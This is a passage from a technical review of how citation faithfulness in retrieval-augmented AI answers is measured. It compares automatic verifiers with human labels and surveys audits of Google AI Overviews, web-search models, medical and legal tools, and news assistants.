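Knowing which passages a model used may also help predict its mistakes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B answer 1,000 questions from each of two benchmarks, then asked it whether its answers were correct. It distinguished right from wrong answers substantially better when it reread only the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest than when it reread the whole context. Part of this gain may come from having less to read, since the comparison did not include an equally short selection of sentences chosen for relevance.

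## Tests of automatic citation checkers against human judgement

Most of the citation scores so far come from an automatic verifier, because human checking is slow and expensive. Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate of about a dollar per example in *AttributionBench*. The verifier's mistakes become part of the score. For example, when Gao and colleagues kept the best-cited of four answers on ASQA, the improvement measured with the verifier that had picked the answers was almost twice what human judges found.

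### How researchers test a verifier

Researchers test a verifier on pairs of claims and passages that people have already labelled as supported or unsupported. The verifier's recall is the share of supported pairs it accepts, and its specificity is the share of unsupported pairs it rejects. This recall is different from citation recall, which describes an answer. Both numbers are needed because a verifier that accepts every pair has a recall of 100% but a specificity of 0%.

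The human labels are uncertain too, so careful studies have several people label the same pairs and report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with trained assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both labelled 6,742 pairs of answer sentences and cited passages as full, partial or no support, and they chose the same label 56% of the time. The assessors chose "no support" for 35% of the pairs, while GPT-4o chose it for 18%. On other topics, where the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before deciding, they agreed with it 72% of the time. Some of that increase may come from assessors deferring to the model.

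The assessors were sometimes wrong. Another person re-judged 537 of the disputed pairs and agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original assessor about a third of the time. Some assessors had overlooked a supporting sentence in the middle of a passage. Because the sample contained only disputed pairs, it doesn't show that GPT-4o is more reliable overall. The 45 competing systems ranked similarly under both sets of labels, so a verifier can be good enough to compare systems without giving an accurate rate for any of them.

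Some studies exclude claims whose labels are in doubt. *GANDR* (2026), which checks legal answers, had two law-trained annotators label 148 claims. They agreed well (κ = 0.85), and the verifier was tested only on the 131 claims they labelled the same way. This makes the reference labels more reliable but probably removes the hardest cases.

### Five verifiers and one set of answers

Goo, Kim and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, measured how far the choice of verifier changes the result. Four open models with 27 to 35 billion parameters answered questions about the scientific literature. They used two published pipelines, OpenScholar and PaperQA2, and a simpler baseline. Five verifiers then checked the citations. Goo and colleagues had tested each verifier on 208 labelled pairs from SciFact, a set of scientific claims:

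| Verifier | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore, a 3-billion-parameter model trained to check attribution | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| OpenScholar's own checker | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating RAG | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| DeBERTa, an entailment model | 0.25 | 0.97 |

The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% with AttrScore to about 18% with DeBERTa. A little of this range is due to differences between the systems, because the 3% is for the baseline and the pipelines' rates were a few points higher with every verifier. On the same outputs, the rates still differed between verifiers by a factor of three to six.

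The verifiers differ mainly in their threshold for judging a claim supported. AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa also give continuous scores, and each scores a supported SciFact pair above an unsupported one 87–90% of the time. GPT-4o therefore had no advantage over the much smaller DeBERTa, which runs on a single graphics processor, when both were set to catch the same share of unsupported claims.

Goo and colleagues also compared the individual verdicts of these three verifiers on 300 citations. Each pair of verifiers agreed on 83–92% of them, but mostly because all three accepted nearly everything. Their published percentages imply the following numbers of flagged citations:

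| Pair of verifiers | Flagged by each | Flagged by both | Agreement on flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore and GPT-4o | 13 and 20 | 5 | 0.30 |
| AttrScore and DeBERTa | 13 and 53 | 9 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o and DeBERTa | 20 and 53 | 11 | 0.30 |

Agreement on flags is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags. The same measure was 0.90–0.96 for supported citations. Goo and colleagues conclude that no single set of flags is trustworthy.

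Part of this disagreement comes from a difference in strictness. AttrScore flagged 13 citations and DeBERTa flagged 53, so their agreement could not exceed 0.39, and DeBERTa flagged nine of AttrScore's 13. AttrScore and GPT-4o flagged similar numbers of citations but mostly different ones, which is stronger evidence of real disagreement. However, the counts are small, and the 95% confidence interval for that pair's agreement runs from 0.08 to 0.50.

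### How a strict verifier inflates the rate

Suppose that 10 of 100 citations are unsupported, and that two verifiers have the error rates that AttrScore and GPT-4o had on SciFact.

| | Recall 0.90, specificity 0.54 | Recall 0.46, specificity 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| Supported citations wrongly flagged (of 90) | 9.0 | 48.6 |
| Unsupported citations flagged (of 10) | 5.4 | 9.2 |
| Reported as unsupported | 14.4 | 57.8 |
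| Share of flags that are correct | 38% | 16% |

The strict verifier catches nearly all of the 10 bad citations but reports almost six times the true rate, because even a moderate error rate on the 90 good citations produces more false alarms than there are bad citations. The lenient verifier's total is closer to the true count partly because its 4.6 missed citations offset some of its nine false alarms.

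If the error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that dates from 1978:

true supported share = (accepted share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

The strict verifier accepts 42.2% of the citations, so the formula gives (0.422 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.46 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.342 / 0.38 = 90%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. At 0.38, an error of one point in the accepted share becomes an error of 2.6 points in the result. The error rates also have to come from human labels. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, narrowing the confidence interval to 10 points takes about 200 labelled cases.

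The correction still works when the share of supported citations changes, as long as the verifier's error rates stay the same, but they changed in Goo and colleagues' data. GPT-4o accepted 93.3% of the 300 citations, and putting that figure into the formula with its SciFact error rates gives an impossible supported share of 224%. At its SciFact recall of 0.46, GPT-4o would have flagged 54% of the citations even if all of them had been supported, but it flagged less than 7%. This is probably because a model writing from a passage stays close to the passage's wording, which makes support easier to recognize than in SciFact.

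The mismatch also weakens one of Goo and colleagues' explanations. They attribute much of the rise under strict verifiers to false alarms, based on DeBERTa's recall of 0.25 on SciFact. False alarms probably contribute, but the SciFact result cannot show how much.

### Verify, re-attribute, flag

Goo and colleagues accept that the verifier will make mistakes and try to limit how many bad citations get through. Their procedure has three steps:

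1. **Verify.** AttrScore checks the claim against the whole cited passage, in overlapping windows of 600 characters. One supporting window is enough.
2. **Re-attribute.** If no window supports the claim, BM25, a keyword-ranking formula, proposes the best match among the other supplied passages. AttrScore checks this passage, and the system moves the citation there if it supports the claim.
3. **Flag.** Otherwise the system marks the citation as unverified and leaves the sentence for a person to review.

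In one case, a model wrote that certain attacks reveal leaks of sensitive information, but cited a passage that mentioned only sensitive training data. BM25 retrieved another passage that described such an attack, and the system cited that passage instead, without changing the sentence.

On 1,375 questions about research papers from the QASA benchmark, BM25 ranked the right passage first 69% of the time, compared with 76% for the best language model and 3% for random choice. But BM25 can't distinguish passages that support a claim from passages that contradict it, because both share the claim's vocabulary. For the claim "Employees in Ireland get 20 weeks of paid parental leave", it would probably select the 2023 handbook, whose sentence differs only in the number. The verifier should reject that passage, and because the system tries only the top candidate, the system would then flag the claim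 instead of finding the 2026 rule. In the deployed answers, repair was seldom possible because most of the truly unsupported claims had no support in any supplied passage.

The flagging threshold comes from split conformal calibration on citations known to be unsupported. With the threshold set to guarantee a 90% catch rate, the system flagged 90% of the unsupported held-out QASA pairs. On the deployed answers, the same threshold flagged 3.3% of OpenScholar's citations and 6.1% of PaperQA2's, so a reviewer would have few citations to check.

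### When the bound carries over to new data

The guarantee holds only if the unsupported citations in the calibration set resemble those the system will produce. In QASA, each unsupported pair combined a claim with an unrelated passage from the same paper. AttrScore gave these pairs an average score of 0.20, but it gave an average of 0.50 to the 71 unsupported SciFact pairs, whose passages are on topic. The threshold that caught 90% of the unsupported QASA pairs caught only 37% of the SciFact ones.

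Raising the threshold from 0.42 to 0.83 restored the catch rate to 90%, but the system then flagged about 46% of deployed citations. The light workload therefore depended on easy calibration examples. The SciFact passages are unusually hard because they contradict their claims outright. Goo and colleagues therefore expect real errors to fall between the two sets in difficulty.

They advise users to label at least 200 flagged citations from their own system and recalibrate. But flagged citations exclude the errors that the verifier missed, so calibrating on them alone would set the threshold too low. The sample should come from all citations and include at least 200 unsupported ones. If 5% of citations are unsupported, that means labelling about 4,000.

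### What entailment leaves out

Even a perfect entailment model would misjudge some citations, according to Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*. The standard test compares a sentence only with the passages it cites, which causes several problems:

- It ignores better sources. A science-fiction script that mentions inertia gets full marks even if the search also returned a physics textbook.
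- It gives a partly supportive citation no credit, even when no better passage exists.
- It penalizes sentences that need no citation, such as a restatement of the question, a sum based on earlier sentences, or an admission that the documents contain no answer.

To build a better reference, Xu and colleagues collected 1,200 answers from four models. Three annotators decided where each statement came from, proposed changes to its citations and rated them from 1 to 5. About 13% of the statements did not come from the retrieved passages. The annotators agreed fairly well in their ratings, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure related to kappa) of 0.77.

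Xu and colleagues measured how closely automatic scores tracked these ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Citation recall, calculated with an older entailment model, reached 0.41 for individual statements. A similar score that used GPT-4o as the judge and also allowed for partial support reached 0.61. Their own method reached 0.73. It gives GPT-4o the question, the full answer and all the retrieved passages, and asks it to make corrections before giving a rating.

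More than half of the improvement therefore came before the new framework, probably from the stronger judge and the finer scale. The new method also has an advantage in this comparison because its prompts follow the same guidelines that the human raters followed.

The framework treats a statement drawn entirely from the model's memory as "not applicable", because no retrieved passage could support it. This is debatable. In the leave example, it would leave the invented six weeks' notice out of the score, although that sentence most needs checking. Only 3.1% of statements in the benchmark were of this kind, but the share could be higher in systems with poor retrieval.

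### Verifiers that work on one dataset and fail on another

Early tests of verifiers were hard to compare because each used its own data and labels. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced AttrScore, found that GPT-4 was about 85% accurate on answers from Microsoft's Bing search engine. The paper warned that GPT-4 had also powered Bing, so it was in effect judging its own output.

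Li and colleagues combined seven human-labelled datasets in AttributionBench, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. Even after training on this data, GPT-3.5 scored only about 80% on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. The researchers also examined more than 300 errors by a prompted GPT-3.5. In about two thirds, the model missed a detail, such as a wrong number, or an inference. In another 26.8%, the annotators had seen the whole web page but the model had only an extract, so some of these "errors" may have been reasonable judgements of the text it had.

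*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tested eight automatic scorers on five of these datasets. The table shows how often three of the scorers rated a supported claim above an unsupported one, so 0.50 is chance. The entailment model was trained on general sentence pairs, BERTScore compares the meanings of individual words, and MiniCheck was built to check claims against documents.

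| Dataset | Entailment model | BERTScore | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch (search engines) | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| ExpertQA (specialist questions) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| HAGRID (long answers, short quotations) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight on AttributedQA but close to chance on LFQA. Doubling the amount of text it could read made no difference, so cut-off passages do not explain the failure. Answer length does not explain it either, since the model did well on HAGRID's long answers. Another entailment model scored 0.72 on LFQA, which suggests that the problem lies in this model rather than in entailment.

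None of the eight scorers stayed close to the best on all of the first four datasets in the table. Choosing the scorer with the best average on three of them and applying it to the fourth gave an average loss of 0.17 relative to the best scorer for that dataset. MiniCheck was the safest single choice, with an average loss of 0.04. A designer therefore learns little about how a scorer will perform on their own data from its results on somebody else's.

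### How recent models perform

Large language models perform more consistently across datasets than the automatic scorers. Ding and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge, and it scored 0.73 to 0.92 on the same four datasets. However, it cost about a hundred times as much as the automatic scorers, and 15% of its outputs contained no usable score.

Ding and colleagues also had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 claims. The two models agreed closely with each other (κ = 0.83) but only moderately with the human labels (κ about 0.47). Ding and colleagues warn that agreement between models does not prove them right. But the human labels could also be at fault, given the TREC assessors' oversights and the annotators who saw more text than the models. On ExpertQA, where the models matched the labels only 58% and 63% of the time, none of the eight scorers did much better than chance either.

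Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight models from 2025 and 2026 on 624 citations in a long report, after deliberately introducing errors into about 60% of its claims. The models rejected 86% of the claims with the subtlest changes and nearly all of those that reversed a fact. Their main weakness was that they also rejected 18–47% of good citations. The models' F1 scores on factual support were statistically indistinguishable, although the most expensive model cost 49 times as much as the cheapest.

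GPT-OSS-120B was much stricter than GPT-5.4-mini, although their F1 scores were similar (0.65 and 0.67). It rejected 47% of the supported citations, while GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18%. The F1 scores imply that GPT-OSS-120B accepted about 2% of the unsupported citations and GPT-5.4-mini about 14%. At those rates, if 10 of 100 citations were unsupported, GPT-OSS-120B would report about 52 as unsupported and GPT-5.4-mini about 25. Recent models can therefore still considerably overstate the share of unsupported citations.

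Only 18.4% of the citations in this test were supported according to the reference labels, so the rejection rates are based on about 115 cases. A panel of models proposed the labels and a person then reviewed them, but two of the eight models tested were on that panel. Neither 2026 study tested the strongest models of late 2026. Specialist material is also difficult to check. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that checking whether a legal source supports a proposition remains hard even when the verifier already has the right source.

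### How to read a citation statistic

An informative citation statistic would look like this: "Of the sentences that need a citation, 8% lack full support in the complete text of the pages they cite, as measured by verifier V, which had a recall of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.85 on 400 labelled sentences from this system." Most published figures omit some of these details.

The verifier's name matters because rates from different verifiers aren't comparable. Its error rates should be measured on the system under study, since error rates measured elsewhere can produce absurd corrections like the 224% above.

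The rate of unsupported content can differ several-fold depending on whether sentences or claims are counted. Suppose an answer has five sentences with four claims each, and two of the sentences each contain one unsupported claim. Then 40% of the sentences but only 10% of the claims are faulty. Counting claims also adds a source of error, because software has to split the text into claims. *GANDR* acknowledges that its annotators labelled claims the tool had already extracted, so they couldn't notice any it had dropped.

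A citation score penalises missing citations if it is averaged over all sentences, but not if it is averaged over citations. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three sentences, one fully supported by its citation, one partly supported, and one with no citation. Partial support earns half a point, so the score is 1.5/2 = 0.75 per citation but 1.5/3 = 0.50 per sentence. The track checks only the first source cited in each sentence, so a sentence that needs two sources together can't receive full marks.

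The ranking of models can reverse depending on which statements are counted in the denominator. When Xu and colleagues counted every statement that needed a citation, Llama 3 70B scored 0.91 and GPT-4o scored 0.90. When they counted only statements that had a citation, GPT-4o scored 0.95 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.93. LongCite-8B, a model trained specifically to cite, rose from 0.56 to 0.85 with the second method because it left many statements uncited.

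Finally, the text the verifier saw can differ from the text a reader would see. Goo and colleagues warn that checking only the beginning of each passage raises the apparent unsupported rate severalfold, because the support may come later. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), three model judges rated how verifiable medical answers were but did not see the references, so they could assess only whether an answer looked well referenced. They gave three kinds of answer nearly the same average scores, from 4.34 to 4.59, and agreed with one another slightly less than chance would predict.

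## Audits of deployed answer engines and professional tools

Researchers outside a company can audit its system by sending it questions and comparing the answers with the pages it cites. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) used human judges to audit four early products this way: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences in the answers, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

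Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, describes a Tow Center for Digital Journalism test of whether eight search tools could identify where a text came from. Testers gave the tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. For every excerpt, an ordinary Google search returned the original article among the first three results. The tools often guessed when they should have declined to answer, and some invented links. The paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones. The results provide little evidence about whether a cited page supports a claim.

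### Google's AI Overviews: 98,020 claims

Google's AI Overviews are machine-written summaries that appear above the ordinary search results and reach more than two billion people. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and 7,583 of them (13.7%) returned an overview. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of other searches. More than a third of the overviews were about sports.

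The audit had three steps:

1. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each overview into claims that make sense on their own, about 13 per overview.
2. Software downloaded the pages that the overview cited, typically eight. It left out social media and video sites, which tend to block automated access.
3. Grok compared each claim with the full text of all these pages and gave it one of five labels.

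| Label | Meaning | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim. | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. |
| Vague | The pages support it only loosely or by inference. | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars end around 10:30 p.m. (One page gives this time for 2025.) |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree with each other. | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film. (One page gives 2023.) |
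| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim. | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon. (The page describes a flyby.) |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it. | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026. |

Xu and colleagues count the last three labels, 11.0% of the claims, as unsupported. For 4.1% of the claims, at least one cited page conflicts with what the overview states. The other 7.0% are missing from the text that the software could retrieve, but many of them may be true.

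Unsupported claims were spread widely. Only 41.9% of the overviews had support for every claim, but just 2.7% had support for fewer than half.

### How firm the 11% is

Two annotators checked the extraction step on 100 overviews. They found 24 faulty claims among 1,379, but Grok had missed 273 facts, about a sixth of the total. The missed facts were never checked, so the 11.0% applies only to the facts that Grok extracted.

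The annotators also reviewed 20 verdicts for each label and agreed with 98 of the 100. In both errors, Grok rated the support too highly. The agreement is strong, but the sample for each label is small. If a label were wrong 10% of the time, a sample of 20 would contain no errors about one time in eight. The annotators also worked only from the pages that Grok had matched to the claim, so they may have missed support on other pages.

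The missing social media pages probably inflate the rate. Xu and colleagues found that 5,658 of the claims labelled "incorrect" or "omitted" came from overviews that cited at least one such page. Counting all of these claims as supported would lower the unsupported share to 5.3%. But the study labels a claim "ambiguous" if one page supports it and another contradicts it, and still counts it as unsupported. Even if the missing pages supported all of these claims, only the "omitted" ones would change to supported, and the rate would be about 6.7%.

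Weather searches also inflate the share of claims counted as unsupported. Google takes temperatures and forecasts from live data feeds, and the researchers sometimes saved the cited pages hours or days later, when the numbers had changed. As a result, only 48.2% of the claims about climate and weather counted as supported.

The "vague" label, by contrast, lowers the unsupported rate. The page about the 2025 Oscars does not establish when the 2026 ceremony ends, so that claim fails under the strict definition of support. Counting every vague claim as unsupported would raise the rate to 15.4%. The same verdicts can therefore give rates from about 7% to 15%, depending on how one treats missing pages and loose support.

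Xu and colleagues also compared the credibility of the sources, using a published score from 0 to 1 that combines several ratings of news sites. Pages cited in the overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all results on the first page. They had no advantage over the first five results, which averaged 0.740, compared with 0.734 for pages cited in the overviews for the same searches.

Xu and colleagues report that source quality was largely independent of whether claims were supported, which would mean that better sources alone won't fix unsupported claims. However, the five topics with the highest share of supported claims (health, politics, science, business and hobbies) are all among the six with the most credible sources. This pattern doesn't establish a link, because topics differ in many other ways. A correlation across individual overviews would be better evidence, but the main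 text doesn't report one.

### CiteTrace: ten models with web search

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared products from five companies using a dataset they call CiteTrace. They took questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites on subjects such as medicine, law and bicycle repair. They chose subjects that require expertise and where companies have a commercial interest in the answer.

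Between 26 March and 9 April 2026, the researchers sent 400 questions from each community to ten models with web search. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity, and included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used the companies' APIs, so the consumer apps may behave differently.

The 112,000 answers contained 1.27 million citations. The researchers could download 58.3% of the cited web addresses, which accounted for 63.2% of the citations. Downloads failed most often for forums (67.9%) and least often for news sites (19.6%). Removing code fragments and other unusable text left 761,495 pairs of cited text and source.

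A single model, GPT-4o-mini, judged every pair. For fidelity, it chose between five verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The source contains the claim. | 61.2% |
| Amplified | The answer drops a qualifier or widens the claim. | 7.1% |
| Contradicted | The source concludes the opposite. | 1.1% |
| Misattributed | The source has related content but doesn't make this claim. | 6.1% |
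| Fabricated | The claim isn't in the source. | 24.5% |

The headline figure, that 30.6% of citations "distort their sources", is the sum of the last two rows. For four out of five of these citations, the judge found that the claim was absent from the source, which is different from distortion. Citations to pages that contradict the answer don't count as failures at all.

One of the paper's examples suggests that the judge was too strict. GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die, and cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The judge called this fabricated, and Seo and colleagues confirmed the verdict by searching the page for "99.4%" and other phrases from the sentence. But the page gives estimates of 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which imply a survival rate of 99.4%. Rashkin and colleagues' definition of attribution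 allows this kind of inference, as their example of George Harrison's age shows.

Human annotators agreed well with the judge on 200 test pairs (κ = 0.86). Seo and colleagues still warn that a different judge could change the absolute rates, and they treat the comparisons between models as their main result.

### Suitable sources

The second headline figure, 27.1%, is the share of citations to unsuitable sources. The judge classified each source by subject and type of publisher, and a fixed table assigned each combination a score from 1 to 5. A blog on a medical subject scores 1, while a forum on programming scores 5 because programmers rely on such forums. Sources that score 1 or 2 count as unsuitable. In medicine, law and finance, 38.3% of citations were to unsuitable sources, compared with 21.1% in other subjects.

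This score depends on the type of publisher, not the quality of the individual page, so a careful blog post by a physicist fails automatically and a careless page on a university site passes. A panel of 100 specialists gave the combinations of subject and publisher ratings similar to those in the table, which supports using the table as a general guide but not for judging individual pages.

A third score measured whether the source's purpose suited the question. For example, a sales page would be a poor source for a plain fact. Only 5.1% of citations failed this test.

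The two larger problems affected different companies:

| Provider | Misattributed or fabricated | Unsuitable source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.9% | 31.3% |
| Perplexity | 28.2% | 30.5% |
| Google | 31.9% | 31.4% |
| xAI | 41.6% | 24.7% |
| OpenAI | 43.8% | 11.7% |

The sentence about Covid-19 survival cited an ideal source but did not reflect it faithfully. In the opposite case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked why people should avoid exercise after giving blood and cited a fitness app's blog that supported its sentence almost word for word. GPT-5 took 42% of its citations from official institutions and 5% from blogs, compared with about 12% and a third for Anthropic's two models.

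Seo and colleagues call this a trade-off that affects every model. But the study covers only five providers, so the pattern depends heavily on the contrast between Anthropic and OpenAI. Google's models did poorly on both measures, and the results don't show that improving one measure would worsen the other.

Differences in how the researchers extracted the text could also explain part of the pattern. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they checked the two sentences before each citation marker, so if the marker belonged only to the second sentence, the first could make a good citation fail. For Anthropic and Google, they used structured fields. The field they name for Anthropic is "cited_text", which in Anthropic's Citations feature holds words copied from the source. If they compared those words with the page, Anthropic's low failure rate would be almost automatic, but it is unclear from their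 description whether they did. They also kept only the first 50,000 characters of each page, which could cut off supporting text in long official documents and penalize the models that cite them most.

### How much depends on the provider

Seo and colleagues attribute 88–96% of the variance between ten models' average citation quality to the provider, and suggest that the companies' search systems matter more than their models. Among individual citations, however, they calculate that the model accounts for only about 9% of the variation in fidelity and about 4% of the variation in suitability. Most of the variation is therefore between citations from the same model.

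The two Perplexity models, which share a search system, further complicate the explanation. The standard model misattributed or fabricated 34.1% of its citations, compared with 18.0% for the reasoning model, which cited about half as many sources. The share of unsuitable sources was nearly the same for both. Reasoning made no such difference for xAI's two models.

The paper also reports the share of answers that contain at least one failed citation of any of the three kinds. Rates ranged from 71.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 96.1% for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning, and four of the ten models exceeded 90%. The paper gives the maximum as both "up to 90%" and "up to 96%" of users. The results for individual models support the higher figure, but they are shares of answers, and the study didn't observe any users.

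In Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers, 13.1% of citations failed on fidelity, but 62.9% of answers contained at least one such failure, largely because each answer had nearly 13 checkable citations on average. If failures were independent and every answer had the average number of citations, about 83% of answers would contain one, so failures probably cluster in some answers.

### Medical answers

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, tested Google's overviews again on 16–18 September 2026, this time using 3,611 health questions from the HealthBench benchmark. Physicians wrote the benchmark's grading criteria for each question. The median question had 31 words, far more than a typical search. Google gave an overview for 96.4% of the questions, and 9.4% of those overviews cited no source.

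The researchers treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement. HallOumi, an open model built to check claims, compared each statement with the pages attached to it. A statement passed if at least half of its factual sentences had support. The 24,060 statements divided as follows:

| Kind of statement | Share |
|---|---|
| Cited, and the researchers could check it | 50.6% |
| Factual, but without a citation | 20.8% |
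| Heading or conversational text | 17.8% |
| Undecided because a cited page was unreadable | 10.9% |

HallOumi classified 47.1% of the statements in the first row as supported. In one unsupported case, the overview advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump to the head, but none of the cited pages included that advice.

HallOumi was stricter than the human coders. On 100 statements they had labelled, it accepted 76% of the supported ones and rejected 91% of the unsupported ones. Agnoli and colleagues used a 1978 formula to correct for these error rates and got an estimate of 56.7%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%, because the error rates come from only 100 statements.

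GPT-4.1 then graded the overviews against the physicians' criteria. They earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness, losing points mostly because they left out expected content. For some questions, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions contained one. An overview's score for accuracy and completeness had no relation to its share of supported statements (a correlation of 0.01), and overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them.

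The pages cited by the overviews were also slightly weaker than the top five ordinary results, scoring lower on four of six criteria, such as whether a page discloses its funding. Agnoli and colleagues contrast this with Xu and colleagues' finding that overviews cite more credible sites. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because Xu and colleagues found no such advantage when they looked only at the top five results.

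An earlier medical audit, by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), introduced an automatic checker called SourceCheckup and tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers lacked full support from their sources. Some of the models had no web search and had to produce references from memory, so the result for GPT-4o with web search, a system from 2024, is more relevant to retrieval. About 30% of that system's statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

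### Legal research tools

Lawyers can buy tools that search a curated collection of cases and statutes instead of the open web. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford report a spring 2024 test of three of these tools (Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) on about 200 legal questions. Human reviewers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or claimed that a source supported something it did not.

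By this definition, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, Westlaw's tool on about 33%, and GPT-4 without a legal database on 43%. Retrieval from a professional collection therefore reduced hallucinations but was far from eliminating them.

Although their rates were equal, Lexis+ AI was much more useful than Ask Practical Law AI. Lexis+ AI answered about 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI answered only about a fifth accurately because it often declined to answer or gave an incomplete answer.

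Asked about the legal standard for abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. This error closely resembles the outdated leave rule. A verifier would accept the description because the old decision supports it.

### News assistants

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) describes an audit it worked on with the BBC. Twenty-two public broadcasters from 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news. Journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025, according to a BBC/EBU toolkit.

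Radiodays Europe reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem and 31% had a sourcing failure. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 20% had major accuracy problems, and Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

Sourcing problems caused most of Gemini's poor result. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports that 72% of Gemini's answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants. It also reports that ChatGPT named Francis as the current Pope several months after his death.

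The journalists judged more than citations, so the 45% figure is not a rate of unsupported claims. An answer can fail for lack of context even if every sentence matches its source.

### Why the rates are so far apart

The four audits that checked citations directly differ in nearly every part of their method:

| Audit | Unit | Compared with | Judge | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Sentence | Its citations | People | 48.5% |
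| Xu and colleagues | Claim | All pages cited in the overview | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 11.0% |
| Seo and colleagues | Citation | The cited page | GPT-4o-mini | 30.6% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Paragraph or bullet point | The pages attached to it | HallOumi | 52.9% (43.3% corrected) |

Xu and colleagues found that 11.0% of the claims in Google's overviews were unsupported, and that 58.1% of the overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. Counted by answer, the overviews look worse than the news assistants, whose figure was 45%, although the two figures measure different things. Researchers sometimes confuse the two units. Xu and colleagues quote SourceCheckup's range of 50–90% as a share of statements, but it is a share of answers.

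The result also depends on which cited pages a claim is checked against. Suppose the leave assistant gives the 20 weeks in one sentence and cites the managers' guide, then cites the 2026 handbook for another sentence. Xu and colleagues' method would count the first claim as supported because the handbook is cited somewhere in the answer, but Agnoli and colleagues' method would not. The stricter rule better reflects what a reader finds when clicking the citation beside a sentence.

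Health questions provide the clearest comparison, since both teams tested the same Google product. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of the health claims in their spring 2026 sample, though only 74 overviews were about health. In September, Agnoli and colleagues estimated the share at 47.1%, or 56.7% after correction. Google may have changed the product in between, but the methods also differ enough to produce a large gap.

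Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their questions were harder, but difficulty had only a small effect in their own results. Support fell from 52.2% for the simplest questions to 46.3% for the most complex, and it was 49.9% for single questions of up to 44 words. Trending health searches may be easier than any of these, but the verifier probably matters more. Agnoli and colleagues mention another test of overviews with HallOumi, which the *New York Times* reported in April 2026. It found a support rate of 67%, which is 22 points below Xu and colleagues' overall rate for roughly the same period.

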